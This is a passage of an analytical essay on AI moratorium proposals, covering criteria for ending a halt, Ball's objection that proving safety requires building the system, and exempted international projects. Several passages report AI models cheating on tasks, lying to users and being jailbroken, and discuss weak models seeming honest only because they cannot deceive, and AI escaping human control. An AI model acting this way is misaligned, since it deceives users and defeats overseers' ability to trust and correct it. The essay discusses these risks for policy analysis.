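| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Not known | Not stated | AI short of superintelligence | Nobody named; scientific consensus and public support |
| Tegmark's "FDA for AI", top class | Not yet, he says | On weaker systems | All lower classes, with graded standards | Independent experts, on the company's safety case |
| Miotti's cap at 10²⁴ operations | Left to one international project | Above the cap, only inside that project | Small systems freely; middling ones with evidence of safety | The project and world leaders, on evidence of safety |
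| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Perhaps after decades | Within limits on scale and subject | Existing models and specialised AI | A council led by the United States and China; conditions still open |

Tegmark's version is the least like a ban in that it alone would let a single company end its own halt by making a good enough argument.

### Writing the end of a moratorium

Few people have written about how a moratorium on AI would end. Finke compared eight earlier agreements, including the main nuclear treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris climate agreement, and found that none specified criteria for ending the agreement. They mostly set out how a country may leave, and some countries did. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would abandon the limits on warships agreed in Washington, and the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. These exits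 depended on what a government wanted rather than on evidence that the danger had passed.

Finke graded the possible ways of ending the restrictions, and no type did well on every criterion. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify and has many precedents, but it doesn't show whether AI has become safe, and companies could spend the last months preparing to race. AI accidents are also easy to count, but a low count under restrictions is poor evidence of what would happen without restrictions, and someone who wanted to keep them could cause an accident on purpose. Progress in safety research and in society's defences would be the most accurate guide, but it is harder to verify and has little precedent.

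A council of experts might judge that progress, for instance by comparing the chance of extinction over 25 years with and without the treaty. Governments may disagree with the council's answer, or care more about unemployment than about AI systems escaping. The council might also be unable to reach a consensus at present. Finke suggests asking AI experts in the United States and China which risks matter and which remedies look promising, and expects contradictory replies with no clear majority.

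Finke recommends a limit of five years. During that time a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing the limit, covering misuse, AI systems beyond human control and severe social disruption. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, any country could leave with four months' notice. Four months is about the shortest time anyone has taken to complete a frontier data centre, so members would have some warning if an outsider began to catch up.

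This plan would begin a halt before anyone had written down what would end it, as the American government did with pathogen research. The expiry date would keep the halt from overrunning as those did. But it would also make resuming development the default, because extending the limit needs agreement. In a deadlock, development would resume after five years even if the safety evidence were still missing, which is the opposite of what a proof requirement is for. A drafter who wants to keep the burden on developers could have the limit continue during a deadlock and require the organisation to publish its conditions by a fixed date, with some penalty for being late.

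### If the proof requires building the system

Ball's objection is the most serious one to any rule that covers development. He told Tegmark that to learn whether superintelligence is safe, researchers "have to build at least big parts of it" and study it under constraint, rather than just speculate. But the rule forbids anyone to build it until the evidence exists. So either the halt never ends, or the government exempts somebody and the exempted group becomes a monopoly, perhaps a "global governmental cartel", holding the most powerful technology in the world.

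Supporters of a halt accept much of Ball's premise. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only at advanced levels of ability, where people could not recover from a failure. That is why they want a halt, and also why Ball doubts that a halt could teach anyone what they need to know. If they are right about both when the problems appear and how severe a failure would be, the experiment that would settle whether a system is safe could also cause a failure people cannot recover from.

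The objection also affects the value of waiting, because a delay that teaches nobody anything is a pure loss, as the worked example on option value showed. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines proposals that set both a ceiling on the monthly chance of catastrophe and a deadline for ending the delay. Gan models a company that divides its growing computing power among customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. The company can meet both limits only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the model's fitted value. If the research is less productive than that, holding to the same ceiling could take years. A halt that deprived safety researchers of the systems they most need to study might push their productivity below that threshold.

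Ball's objection weakens the rebuttal most. A regulator who tells a company to come back with proof, while forbidding the work that would produce it, is not making a real offer. The objection doesn't affect Yampolskiy's position, because he doubts that any proof is possible. The partial concession can say "for now" only if the objection has an answer, and supporters have offered three.

Companies still can't solve the easier versions of the problem found in weaker systems. Scher and colleagues point out that in 2025 people could trick every leading model into producing forbidden output, and that models sometimes cheated on their tasks or lied to users despite their developers' efforts. Researchers can work on these failures without a stronger model, so useful experiments could continue during a halt. Governments could also lift the limit in steps, as Finke assumes they would, and study each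 slightly stronger system before permitting the next, so that Ball's "big parts" would arrive one at a time.

One problem with this method is that a weak model may be honest only because it can't deceive successfully, in which case its good behaviour is weak evidence of how its successors will behave. The steps would also have to be small, since nobody can reliably predict at what scale a dangerous ability will appear. Still, the method is an answer to the charge that a halt leaves nothing to learn from, and it may be enough for systems slightly more advanced than today's.

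A developer might rely on theoretical arguments, as the physicists did before the Trinity test. Tegmark and Omohundro's proofs could show that a system was safe before anyone used it, if somebody made them work on a large model. For now this is more a hope than a plan. Barnett and Scher, who want the halt, say that the field lacks even a theoretical roadmap for solving its known safety problems with confidence. Still, the bomb calculation came very close to proving a negative for one well-defined event, although Ball argued that nobody can prove one.

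Some researchers hope to shorten the wait by having AI systems do the safety research. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may not be able to solve the problem, and that the stronger systems that might solve it are more dangerous to create. Either kind would have to be trustworthy already, or remain useful under safeguards even while working against its makers. The circular problem Ball describes therefore also arises when an AI system replaces the human researcher.

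If neither weaker systems nor theory can supply the last piece of evidence, someone has to build the system itself as a supervised exception. Miotti would give the job to a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), a closed, highly secure laboratory with staff from all the member countries. No one else could work above the cap. Scher and colleagues list a cautious, globally monitored project among the possible conditions for lifting their halt. Barnett and Scher list when such a project could safely begin as one of about 400 open questions on their research agenda.

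An exception of this kind gives the halt a way to end, but it creates the monopoly that Ball predicted. Supporters reply that the present course is worse. By Scher and colleagues' estimate, between one and ten people would control the first superintelligence if a private company built it, and a treaty would give the public time to set up better arrangements. This is a good argument for halting, because nobody has a superintelligence during a halt. It is a weaker defence of the exempted project, because success would give the project's directors the same power, and government backing would not make them safe. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that central control of computing power carries a major risk of authoritarian rule.

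Finke doubts that states would agree to such a project, since it could become powerful compared with any one of them. If the treaty required a particular country to take part before the limits could end, that country could keep the limits in place by staying out.

Drafters could reduce the danger of a monopoly by giving its jobs to separate bodies. In Miotti's plan, the same consortium sets the cap, helps to enforce it and does all the research above it, and its own researchers, with world leaders, decide when the evidence is good enough. The scientists at Los Alamos also judged their own work. An exempted laboratory could instead submit its safety case to an outside body with members from rival governments and no stake in the result, and could publish whatever would not help others build the system. It would then carry the same burden of proof as the companies it replaced.
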